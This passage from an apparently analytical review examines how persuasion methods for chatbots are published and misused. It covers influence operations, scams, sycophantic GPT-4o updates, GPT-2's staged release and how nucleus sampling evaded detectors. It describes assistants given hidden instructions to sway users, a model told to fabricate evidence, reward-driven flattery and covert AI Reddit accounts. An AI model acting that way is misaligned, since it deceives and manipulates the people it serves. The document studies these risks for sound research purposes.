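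The scarcity of persuasive conversations does not fully explain the small average effect. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who had at least one such conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect of 0.034 standard deviations by 0.51 gives about 0.07 for the people the arguments reached, a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

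The familiar assistant could persuade people when they had a reason to discuss the subject. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to talk about social media with an assistant. For about half of them, the assistant had instructions to take a favourable view of it. Opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Participants in the covert group rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues infer that a company that tried this could lose customers. That is plausible, but it relies on what participants said they would do. During the experiment, the covert group sent about as many messages as the others.

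The covert group's assistant differed from the ordinary one only in its hidden instruction. The researchers did not use re-ranking or persuasion training, and they acknowledge that a determined company could achieve more with them. If re-ranking increased the covert effect by a third, an effect of 1 point would become about 1.3. A method for finding more openings for persuasion without making users suspicious could matter more, but researchers have mostly published methods for winning arguments that have already started.

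### Influence operations and their reach

Tadepalli also cites OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations, from 2024. None of the five operations in it scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale, which rates from 1 to 6 how far an operation's material spreads. At level 1 the material stays on one platform, and at level 4 it reaches mainstream media.

OpenAI has since found operations that spread further. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) rates two at the low end of level 4. Its *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian operation at level 5, the first at that level that the company had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Other operations spread less, including a Chinese one in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting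 AI debates in the US* (2026) and a Russian one in its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

| Operation | What the operators used AI for | Observed reach | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stop News", followed up in August 2025 | Videos with an AI newsreader | 172 followers on its main X account; 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos, with no sign of wider sharing | 3 (in 2024) |
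| "Trolling Stone", February 2026 | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader | Fewer than ten reactions to a typical Facebook post; some articles in Argentine news outlets | Low 4 |
| "No Bell", February 2026 | Articles criticising the US and its allies in Africa | About 3,000 followers on one Facebook page; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
| "Tech and Tariffs", June 2026 | Short comments and cartoons about US policy | Little or none | 1 |
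| International Burke Institute, August 2026 | Promoting a self-described expert community | Few views for most posts | Low 3 |
| "Dark Clark", October 2026 | Mainly reports to the operators' superiors; also forged leaks | False stories in news outlets, by the operators' own account | 5 |

The operations with the highest ratings earned them more through distribution than through persuasive writing. "No Bell" placed articles under the name of an academic who does not appear to exist. "Dark Clark" ran a research centre whose Latin American staff apparently did not know that they worked for Russians. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what the centre published seems to have been the staff's own research. In another Russian operation, some AI-written posts received tens of thousands of views while others from the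 same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

None of the operators in the table is known to have used a published persuasion method. Their recorded requests to ChatGPT were ordinary, such as translating an article, writing a batch of comments or leaving out dashes that might show the text was AI-written. Operators were mostly adding AI to tools they already had, which is also how SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details expanding efforts to disrupt malicious use of AI* (2025) described an earlier set of cases. Re-ranking would have required them to build something new. These cases are therefore relevant to the company that supplied the model and to the platforms and editors that carried the material, but hardly relevant to people who publish persuasion methods.

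The ratings also do not measure persuasion. An article on a news site can earn level 4 without convincing anyone, and a private message that changes one official's mind would not register. CyberScoop calls outside engagement an imperfect but important indicator. It also notes that OpenAI, which wants to build data centres in the United States, is not neutral when it reports on a Chinese campaign against them. But the company had little to gain from finding that the campaign failed, which makes that finding more credible.

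### Fraud with a general chatbot

Low response rates are less of an obstacle to fraudsters, who can make a living from a few victims. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a network, very likely in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. The network bought social media advertisements, aimed at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining, that led to a chatbot playing a flirtatious receptionist. The chatbot asked each man what kind of woman he wanted to meet, then sent him to the messaging app Telegram, where human workers and automated accounts continued the conversation. Once he trusted them, a "mentor" used ChatGPT to write messages pressing him to pay for a series of tasks, each more expensive than the last.

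OpenAI thought the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested they earned thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. OpenAI saw the advertisements as a key reason people engaged, so in this case, too, much of the success came from reaching the right people.

A second network posed as law firms that recovered money for fraud victims, then charged the victims fees. It most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, sometimes into American English or the style of a lawyer. Fluent translation gives fraudsters an advantage, but any capable chatbot can provide it.

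In both cases the scammers used a general model with instructions they wrote themselves. The dating network asked ChatGPT how to connect its systems to OpenAI's API, which suggests that it did not have an engineer who could have built a re-ranker unaided. But it had data for training a scorer, since its daily reports recorded the status of every target and how much the scammers expected to take in a final payment. If a network built a re-ranker after reading a paper, the harm to its victims would be evidence about the effects of publication, which these two cases do not provide.

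### Chatbots tuned to keep or please their users

A method can also do harm that nobody intends. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine et al., 2023) describes how researchers at Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with AI characters, tried to make people talk to chatbots for longer. They trained a reward model on signs in users' behaviour that a reply had held their interest, and the app used the model's scores to re-rank the chatbot's replies.

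Their paper appeared about two years before Hackenburg and colleagues applied re-ranking to political opinions. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the method lengthened the average conversation by up to 70% and raised retention, the share of users who came back, by more than 30%. Unlike the influence operations and the scams, this is a clear case of a published dialogue method being used on the public. The inventors also ran the product, so they could see how people used it and could switch the method off.

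The paper includes no measure of whether the users were better off. Someone may keep talking because they enjoy the conversation, or because they are lonely and finding it harder to stop, and the score rises equally in both cases. Lawsuits over companion chatbots allege serious harm, but a complaint about a product does not establish which technique caused the harm. The Chai experiment is therefore good evidence that such a method changes behaviour in real use, but it doesn't show whether the method is harmful. Measuring harm would have been feasible, for instance by asking a sample of users about their sleep and other relationships.

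In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, and the company began to withdraw it within days. In a follow-up post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company blamed a combination of changes that had each looked helpful on their own. One was an additional training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been keeping flattery in check.

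Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but its results on standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery, so the company released this one.

Training a model on people's ratings is a published technique, and it is fair to expect its inventors to warn that raters like to be told they are right. But OpenAI made the decisions that went wrong. It chose how much weight to give the ratings and what to test, and it released the update despite its testers' doubts. The episode is better evidence about how a company should deploy a method than about whether anyone should have published it. It also shows that an operator can see harm early because it has users' ratings and complaints, which the technique's inventors do not have.

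### Undetected campaigns and untraceable methods

Most of what is known about influence operations comes from those that used a company's chatbot and got caught. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the "Dark Clark" operators used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, which exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. If they had written those updates themselves, OpenAI might never have learned of the campaigns.

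A Chinese case suggests that much of an influence operation can happen where an AI developer cannot see it. A user linked to law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit progress reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The reports described a much larger effort with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and AI models running on local computers, outside OpenAI's control. If any group has combined published persuasion methods with an open-weight model, it is more likely to be a group like this than one that asks ChatGPT for help with its comments.

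Private conversations are even harder to observe. OpenAI rated the public posts of an operation called "Vague Focus" at the low end of level 2, but had too little evidence to assess the operators' covert approaches to individuals. For widely used assistants, Velez and colleagues propose independent audits, in which outsiders repeatedly send the same questions and check whether the replies become more political. Such an audit could catch a company that changed its chatbot's instructions, but not a scammer on Telegram, because the scammer would first have to target the auditor.

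Even a complete transcript might not reveal the method, because re-ranking selects from replies the model could have written anyway. The company supplying the model might notice a dozen similar requests at every turn, but it would not see a scorer running on the fraudster's own computer. The use of a published prompt is even harder to identify, since anyone might think of telling a chatbot to use facts and evidence. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that nobody is misusing these methods.

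Investigators who seized the fraudster's computer could find the scorer, and perhaps a copy of the paper, but they would still not know how much of the money the victims would have lost if the fraudster had used an ordinary prompt. To find out, they would need a comparison group. A fraudster might well keep one to learn which messages pay, but nobody else could ethically create one.

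## Release decisions from GPT-2 to persuasion studies

A research team can't both publish and withhold the same work to compare the results, so evidence about release decisions comes from case reports. Readers can learn from these reports what a team withheld and how long others took to get something similar, but not how much harm the delay prevented, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

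### GPT-2 and its staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters and could continue a short prompt with several fairly coherent paragraphs. Crootof explains that machine-learning researchers expected one another to share such advances so that others could check them and the field could progress. OpenAI published a paper and the smallest version of the model, but withheld the larger versions, the training code and key parts of the dataset. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce abuse and spam. In its announcement, OpenAI called this arrangement a "publication experiment".

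When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the trained weights of the larger versions but described the method, so anyone with enough data and computing power could try to train a copy. It released those versions one at a time over the next nine months, which became the best-known example of staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Version released (parameters) | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
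| February | 124 million | Research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions; a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | A template agreement for sharing models; a first report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector; an updated report |

The updated report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), explains that OpenAI wanted to study each version of GPT-2 before releasing a larger one, and to give other researchers and the public time to prepare.

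Four outside groups studied versions of GPT-2 that the public could not yet use, in an early case of structured access. OpenAI either gave them the model under a non-commercial agreement or let them query it through a secure interface. Cornell University studied how readily people believed the model's text, and the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Texas tested how well software could detect its text, and the University of Oregon examined its biases.

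The arrangement was slow to set up. OpenAI negotiated each agreement in detail and concluded that no standard way of sharing models existed. It suggested vetting researchers once and letting them use several models on the same terms, an approach used for some genomics data. It also recognized that every additional partner made a leak or a hack more likely.

### Believable text and imperfect detectors

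Cornell researchers Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article from its opening paragraphs. They picked the most readable three or four of every 20 attempts and asked people whether the stories were credible. People found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The figure was around 75% for the two larger models, statistically similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles.

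Those figures describe what a person could achieve with GPT-2 by throwing away most of its output. Kreps and McCain therefore ran a second study in which a script, instead of a person, removed obviously faulty text. The improvement from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters was smaller than the one from 355 million to 774 million, and it came mainly from the best samples getting better, less from a rise in the average. The last release, in November, therefore probably offered little extra to someone who wanted to produce text in bulk. Many readers who noticed an error explained it away because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

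The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing, and the model quickly learned to produce text reflecting each ideology. Fine-tuning also made its text much harder for an existing detector to recognise. The detector still caught a small percentage of this text with almost no false alarms, which could be enough to raise suspicion about an account that posts often.

OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest model with about 95% accuracy, which would be too low for a large platform. Suppose that 1% of a million posts are machine-written and that the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 posts by people, so about five in six of its warnings would be wrong. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

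The company published the detector anyway and acknowledged that it was dual-use, since an attacker could test drafts against it. It expected platforms to rely on other signs as well, such as how long an account takes to write a message and how many accounts share an internet address.

### Nucleus sampling and the detectors

In April 2019, while OpenAI was holding back the weights of larger GPT-2 models, Holtzman and colleagues at other institutions posted a paper on nucleus sampling. This method draws each word from a shortlist that grows or shrinks with the model's confidence, and it changed what the released weights could do. Anyone who had already downloaded a smaller GPT-2 could switch to it by changing a few lines of code.

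Of the sampling methods that Solaiman and colleagues tested, nucleus sampling produced the text that was hardest to classify. They trained a detector on text that the largest GPT-2 had written with the older top-*k* method. It classified 99.1% of passages correctly when the machine-written ones came from top-*k* sampling. When the same GPT-2 model had used nucleus sampling, the detector's accuracy was only 73.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

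Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which people found top-*k* text significantly harder to spot than nucleus text, the reverse of the result for automatic detectors. An attacker trying to evade automatic filters would therefore have preferred nucleus sampling, while one trying to fool suspicious readers might have kept top-*k*, the older method.

Publishing nucleus sampling helped defenders as well as attackers, so it would be wrong to conclude that Holtzman and colleagues should have withheld it. When OpenAI trained its detector on nucleus text, accuracy on that text rose to 96.0%, and the detector also worked well on text from the other methods. Defenders could do this only because they knew about nucleus sampling. If an attacker had discovered it privately, detectors trained on top-*k* text would have kept missing much of the attacker's output, and nobody would have known why.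 Publication did help attackers until detectors were updated, but no one has traced any actual misuse to it.

The episode shows a weakness in staged release, because a new decoding method can change the risk of a model that is already on thousands of computers. OpenAI judged the risk of each version partly by how convincing and detectable its text was, and both depended on decoding methods that other people were still improving.

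### The search for misuse

OpenAI also watched websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. It saw people discussing how to misuse GPT-2 and found a few explicit plans, but no clear case of anyone sharing malicious code. The people involved seemed to know little about machine learning, and discussion had declined by mid-May.

OpenAI believed that press coverage of its announcement had started the discussion. If so, the warning about misuse was itself what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it alerted people to a model they might otherwise have ignored. The warning seems to have done little harm in this case, but a similar one about a tool that needed no technical skill might have done more.

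The search was likely to miss intelligence agencies and organised criminals, who rarely plan operations on public forums. OpenAI also knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Its finding of minimal misuse therefore applies mainly to attackers with few skills and little money. A delay in releasing the weights was also most likely to affect these attackers, since a well-funded group could train its own model.

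### Two students, two copies

By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. Independent students also replicated it, including Connor Leahy at the Technical University of Munich, who trained a model the size of the largest GPT-2 and announced that he would release it in defiance of OpenAI. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, he changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. In an *Addendum* about the quality of his copy, Leahy wrote that releasing it would have had less impact than releasing the original. But he still expected some effect, and he thought a release would undermine his message.

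In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model so that others could build on it. *OpenGPT-2* observed that OpenAI's strategy relied on such models being difficult to replicate. The Brown release showed that replication was not difficult enough, because it made a model similar to the one OpenAI was withholding public about six months after the announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released its own.

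Solaiman and colleagues accepted the point. They wrote that "security through obscurity" could no longer work because OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released smaller versions, so motivated people could replicate the results. OpenAI had not known in February whether other laboratories were close to publishing something similar, and afterwards it largely could not find out how far the various attempts to replicate GPT-2 had progressed. Without that information, a laboratory can only guess how useful a delay would be. Solaiman and colleagues recommended that laboratories talk to one another before they publish.

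When OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November, other organisations had already published bigger models. The company said it had kept to its plan so that future developers would have a test case of a complete staged release.

### What critics said, and what the case can prove

According to CSET, many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI was seeking media attention. Many also complained that withholding GPT-2 damaged academic openness and made the work harder to replicate and verify. People working on AI policy were more welcoming and appreciated the attempt to develop rules for publishing risky research, even if the model itself was not especially risky.

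The complaint about verification had merit. Leahy and the Brown team replicated the model, but researchers without access to large computers could only wait or apply to become partners. Solaiman and colleagues recognised the unfairness and warned that private sharing should not excessively harm such researchers.

It is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI would have found little discussion of misuse on forums and little malicious code whether the delay deterred misuse or GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing. There is some evidence for the second explanation, since getting convincing messages from the model consistently still took a lot of human supervision. The critics and the company can both fit the outcome to their view. The case does show that a staged release is practicable, since OpenAI kept its largest model from the general public for nine months, although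 the Brown copy was available after about six.

The GPT-2 case also shows how much such a delay depends on the goodwill of outsiders. OpenAI could persuade Leahy but had no power over Gokaslan and Cohen. In *Artefacts of Intelligence*, a thesis that opens with GPT-2 as a case study, Shevlane describes the existing scientific field as an insecure footing for new systems of governance.

Five years later, the delay looked even shorter. Willison (2024) pointed out in *GPT-2 five years later* that training a model of GPT-2's class from scratch then cost around $20. The piece introduced an essay by Jack Clark, one of the OpenAI staff behind the original decision. Clark compared the episode to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Propagandists did start using language models, but they used later models than GPT-2.

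### Grover, DialoGPT, Google's chatbots and CICERO

Other developers made different choices about what to publish. In May 2019, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a model they built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. At first they withheld the largest versions from the public but gave other researchers early access. Because their largest model recognised text by Grover models with 92% accuracy, they argued that publishing strong generators would help defenders.

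OpenAI's later results weaken that argument. Solaiman and colleagues built their detector from RoBERTa, a language model that is not designed to write text, and it consistently outperformed a detector built from a GPT-2 model of the same capacity. If the best detector does not have to be a generator, defenders mainly need many sample texts, which a developer can publish without publishing the weights, as OpenAI had done in May. But published samples cover only the decoding methods and training data that the developer thought to include.

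Microsoft did almost the reverse later in 2019 with DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. It released the trained weights but not the decoder, the program that turns the model's probabilities into replies. Microsoft worried that a model trained on Reddit might produce offensive replies. But a decoder is the easiest part of a chatbot to replace. Two decoding methods, nucleus sampling and top-*k* sampling, were already public, and other programmers soon shared working decoders. Withholding the decoder may have discouraged a few casual users, and it meant that anyone who completed the chatbot did so deliberately, but it is unlikely to have stopped anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

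Google published papers on its conversational models Meena (2020) and LaMDA (2022) but did not release their weights. It also withheld a public demonstration of Meena at first, citing unsolved problems with safety and bias. The Meena paper nevertheless explained how the system generated 20 candidate replies and chose the one it assigned the highest probability. Re-ranking replies for persuasion follows much the same procedure, except that the candidates are scored for persuasiveness.

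The restriction kept LaMDA's weights private but did not stop knowledge of how to build such a model from leaving Google. Two of LaMDA's developers left and founded Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. Google began letting small groups of the public try LaMDA in August 2022. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, Google prepared a public chatbot based on LaMDA and opened it to users in March 2023. This sequence suggests that competition influenced the timing at least as much as progress on safety did, though Google had also spent those years training LaMDA to avoid unsafe replies.

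Meta published CICERO's code with the research paper in November 2022. CICERO plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances in private and often betray them. Over 40 online games against people, it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than once. The system was built to win people's cooperation, but its messages depended on a planning program that handled only Diplomacy moves. Adapting it to sell fake investments would have meant replacing most of it, and by then a fraudster could have used a general chatbot instead. The absence of any known scandal over CICERO's code is therefore weak evidence that publishing a general persuasion method is safe.

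### What the re-ranking team published

Hackenburg and colleagues published a great deal about their re-ranking experiments. The supplement to their 2025 paper describes how they trained the reward model and how many candidate replies it chose from. It also prints the instructions for all eight persuasion strategies, as well as the instruction that told a model to make up evidence whenever a fabrication might persuade better than the truth. Aggregated data and the analysis code are public too.

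The team withheld the raw conversations, citing privacy. Participants had discussed their political opinions, sometimes with personal details. The team could not have posted a working copy of the reward model, because OpenAI's service does not let customers download weights.

The team withheld the conversations to protect participants, but this also makes the method harder to copy. Training the scorer took 56,283 conversations. At £12 an hour, roughly what the team paid in its later project, that many nine-minute conversations would cost about £100,000, excluding survey time and the recruitment company's fees. A government or large political campaign could afford that, but a small fraud operation probably could not. Anyone who could manage with fewer conversations would pay less.

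For their 2026 comparison of AI with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues released the analysis code, the data needed to reproduce their results, 24 example transcripts and the exact instructions they had given the models. They withheld the remaining transcripts under a UK AI Security Institute policy that bars sharing them with third parties. This was partly because of personal data and partly because transcripts marked with how far each conversation had shifted the listener's views could be used to train persuasion models.

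Privacy and misuse call for different remedies. Removing names and personal details might make a transcript safe for the participant, but the transcript would be just as useful for training a scorer. Someone worried only about privacy could therefore publish an edited collection, while someone worried about misuse would still have to restrict it or separate the text from the record of whose opinions changed.

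The policy is stricter than OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-2 because it gives outside academics no way to read the transcripts under a signed agreement. The researchers have published how many claims each conversation contained and how accurate they were, but an outsider who suspects that the models also flattered or pressured people has only 24 examples to examine. Supervised access to the full set would let outsiders check this without releasing the transcripts as training data.

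Still, the team was right to restrict the conversations, which are much harder to replace than a prompt. The drawback is that everyone can still get the prompt behind the fundraising result.

### A misinformation playbook, available on request

In October 2026, Guo, Ye and colleagues at Duke University, the University of Minnesota and the University of Michigan published *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*. They classified the persuasion strategies in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, to teach people and AI systems to recognise those strategies. Because a liar could also use the resulting list, they tested the risk by using it as an attacker would before deciding what to withhold.

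A language model wrote 2,000 false claims about recent events, with varying amounts of help from the playbook. Another model, simulating readers, rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7. Claims written without the playbook averaged 2.68, and those written with its statistics on which strategies are common and which appear together averaged 2.94. False claims that had really circulated about the same events averaged 3.13, so an attacker could have scored higher by copying an existing rumour.

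Guo and colleagues then briefed the simulated readers on the same strategies and reminded them that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. Believability fell by 0.60 points across all the claims. Claims written with the playbook's statistics scored 0.32 points lower with briefed readers than unassisted claims had with unbriefed readers. In this test, publishing the playbook would help defenders more than attackers, provided that the defenders used it.

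That condition is demanding, and the readers were not people, because the team judged it inappropriate to show participants so much deliberately persuasive false content. Nobody therefore knows how much the playbook would help someone deceive a human audience. A separate experiment tested the briefing on 749 US adults. On average, it did not significantly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones, though it helped somewhat with claims on unfamiliar topics. There is therefore much stronger evidence that the playbook can protect machines than that it can protect people.

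Guo and colleagues decided to share the labelled claims, the prompts for generating falsehoods and the 2,000 generated claims only on request, judging each request individually. They reasoned that the tactics are already in wide use but that organising them together may make them easier to deploy. But the paper reports which strategies are most common and which go together, with fear, conspiracy and fabrication at the core, and a reader could put much of that into a prompt in a few minutes. Withholding the prompts therefore makes little difference to honest researchers and only forces an attacker to go through some trial and error. The labelled collection is more worth guarding because it took far more work to produce.

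Other persuasion researchers made different choices in the same year. *MA²P* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for persuasion, acknowledges the risk of manipulation but promises to release the code, prompts and knowledge base, with notes on appropriate use. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) comes with all its data and code and an online demonstration of a simulated person whom a model can try to persuade. *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a training method for multi-turn persuasion that repeatedly probes a simulated listener's beliefs and rewards the model accordingly.

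If a model can learn persuasion from simulated listeners, an imitator doesn't need thousands of recorded conversations with people. The human transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute withholds are probably still more valuable, because simulated listeners may not respond as people do. But each improvement in realism that researchers publish will make withholding the transcripts less effective.

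### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The University of Zurich team that secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on Reddit also withheld a persuasion study, but for reasons that had little to do with misuse. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a forum whose rules forbid undisclosed AI-written ones. For some replies, the team first used a model to guess the other person's age, gender and politics from earlier posts. The forum's users found out from the moderators in April 2025.

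The moderators had asked the university to prevent publication. The university replied that the study had produced important insights at minimal risk, and that suppressing it would be disproportionate. Users were furious, and Reddit threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish.

By then the researchers had already harmed the forum's users by deceiving them and using them as research subjects without consent, and keeping the paper out of a journal could not change that. It could deny the researchers credit, which might discourage others from running similar experiments. This is a reasonable ground for refusing to publish, and it would apply equally if the accounts had persuaded nobody.

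The risk of misuse is a separate argument for withholding the findings, and a weak one. The accounts used a commercial model with written instructions, which a propagandist could set up without reading any paper. A draft with the main result had also circulated before the researchers withdrew, so their decision did not keep the result secret. Platforms and moderators may have lost the most, because they would have benefited from a reviewed account of how the comments escaped notice for four months.

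Participants in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had consented, and two review bodies had approved the research, but the transcripts could still help someone build a more persuasive model. An ethics board that considers only how a study treats its participants would have good reason to object to the Zurich experiment, but no reason to ask what happens to the transcripts of a well-run study.

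## What researchers say in surveys and in their papers

Because ethics boards focus on research participants, researchers usually have to think about misuse themselves. For *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee and colleagues surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP) about misuse between April and June 2022. They advertised the survey on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who took part, 48 completed the survey, and the results cover only them.

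Most respondents (77%) called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked how they prevented misuse of their work, the largest group (31.8%) said they did nothing. Another 22.7% tried to pick tasks they thought would be hard to misuse. One respondent preferred niche tasks that "(hopefully) can't be generalised such that they become harmful". Others wrote ethics statements, described the limits of their work or restricted access to it.

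Testing a persuasion technique only on a harmless task, such as writing charity appeals, does little to prevent its use for harmful purposes.

Respondents mostly considered misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less after submitting the paper. Kaffee and colleagues point out that harms are often easier to identify once the code, data or model exists.

Respondents also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Dialogue systems averaged 3.8, the same as text generation and well above information retrieval, at 2.7. Respondents linked dialogue systems to surveillance and crime. They mentioned manipulation for text generation, but not for dialogue. The survey closed five months before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so people who work on dialogue might well answer differently now.

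Only 37.5% felt positive about the support their institutions gave them in preventing misuse, and 14% had no access to such support.

These percentages are rough. Even if the 48 respondents had been a random sample, a figure such as 46% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Most of them were from Europe and North America. Kaffee and colleagues also expect that people interested in the problem of misuse were more likely to finish the survey, although at least one unsympathetic respondent finished it and commented, "Please don't ruin science." If they are right, the share of all NLP researchers who take no precautions is probably higher than 31.8%.

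Kaffee and colleagues cite another survey from 2022, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, by Julian Michael and colleagues, including Ari Holtzman, the lead author of the nucleus sampling paper. In it, 59% agreed that it is unethical to build easily misusable systems. It is hard to know what they would have thought of any particular method, because someone could agree with the statement and still see nothing wrong with publishing nucleus sampling, which is easy to use for fraud but offers little that is specific to it.

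### Persuasive text, hammers and ethics boards

In October 2024, Van Miltenburg asked specialists in computer-generated text similar questions, after the executive board of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main professional body for NLP, asked each of its special interest groups about dual use. The text-generation group's mailing list had 400 to 500 members, and 23 replied. Because only about 5% responded, the survey can show what concerns exist in the field but not how common they are.

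Respondents named text written to change behaviour as a risk, because it can lead people into bad habits as well as good ones. Three people mentioned scams or phishing. Seven thought some research topics were ethically or legally out of bounds, and their examples included writing persuasive text to manipulate people and encouraging them to form attachments to AI companions. Van Miltenburg replied that there can be good reasons to study each topic they named, as long as researchers handle it with care.

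Two respondents saw little point in the survey, and one compared its first question to asking about the dangers of a hammer. Another wrote that nobody has to use AI. Van Miltenburg answered that nearly all the harms on the list come from other people's use of the technology. This is especially true of persuasion, since the victim of a romance scam did not choose to talk to a chatbot.

As remedies, some respondents wanted researchers to release as much as possible so that others could criticise it, while some wanted ethics boards to assess research proposals. Van Miltenburg noted that researchers in industry may have no such board, so a conference that required approval could exclude them.

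Even researchers who consider the consequences of their work may overlook its effects on society. *Supporting Industry Computing Researchers in Assessing, Articulating, and Addressing the Potential Negative Societal Impact of Their Work* (2024) reports that all but two of the researchers in the study confused these effects with research integrity and the welfare of participants. When asked for an example of assessing harm to society, one described how the team had protected the privacy of participants abroad. Another said that lawyers could deal with any disputes and that a research scientist's responsibility was simply to innovate.

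### Six papers on persuasive dialogue

Ethics statements in recent papers show a similar confusion. The six papers compared here, from 2025 and 2026, are an illustrative sample, so they show what researchers write but not how often they write it.

Three of them use *PersuasionForGood*, a published collection of 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to Save the Children. Zeng, Legaspi and Ikeda trained a program to choose among 27 persuasion strategies using a running estimate of the listener's personality (*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation*, 2026). Nozue, Nakano and colleagues put 31 strategies from psychology, economics and communication research into a prompt (*Enhancing Persuasive Dialogue Agents by Synthesizing Cross-Disciplinary Communication Strategies*, 2026). Ma, Chen and colleagues trained a model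 on simulated people whose beliefs, intentions and emotions changed during the conversation (*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, 2026). They applied the same training to price haggling and emotional support.

The *MA²P* team built a group of AI agents that work out what a listener believes and wants, then choose a strategy that has worked before on similar subjects. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to make a small model better at changing another model's stance. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *I understand your perspective*, studied why people find arguments written by language models persuasive, but did not propose a method.

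| Paper | Technique | Who judged or listened | Risk named | Safeguard offered | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MA²P* | Agents that reuse successful strategies | Simulated listeners; two students compared transcripts | Manipulation | No political persuasion or targeting of sensitive traits | Prompts; code and knowledge base promised, with usage notes |
| Ma and colleagues | Reinforcement learning on simulated people | Simulated listeners; five graduate students compared dialogues | Undue influence | No claim that the system is ready for deployment | Nothing announced in the main text |
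| Nozue and colleagues | Prompt with 31 strategies | Simulated listeners; human raters compared dialogues | Manipulation and psychological stress | Three-stage safety plan, not yet built | List of strategies, in an appendix |
| Zeng and colleagues | Reinforcement learning with estimated personality | Simulated listeners | Manipulation | Emphasis on consent and transparency; stronger safeguards left for later | Nothing announced |
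| Cheng and You | Reinforcement learning against another model | Simulated listeners; 45 people assessed transcripts | Dual use in general | Call for technical safeguards and regulation | Prompts, in an appendix |
| Dönmez and Falenska | None (an analysis) | Crowdworkers judged arguments | Models trained to persuade particular groups | Advice against misuse | Code and data |

Much of the reassurance the teams offer is about how they ran their own experiments, which does not limit what readers can do with the methods. The *MA²P* team wrote that it had not deceived or influenced any real users. Ma and colleagues noted that they paid their raters fairly and obtained their consent. Cheng and You wrote that they had used no human subjects, although they recruited 45 people to assess transcripts.

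### How the safeguards compare with the methods

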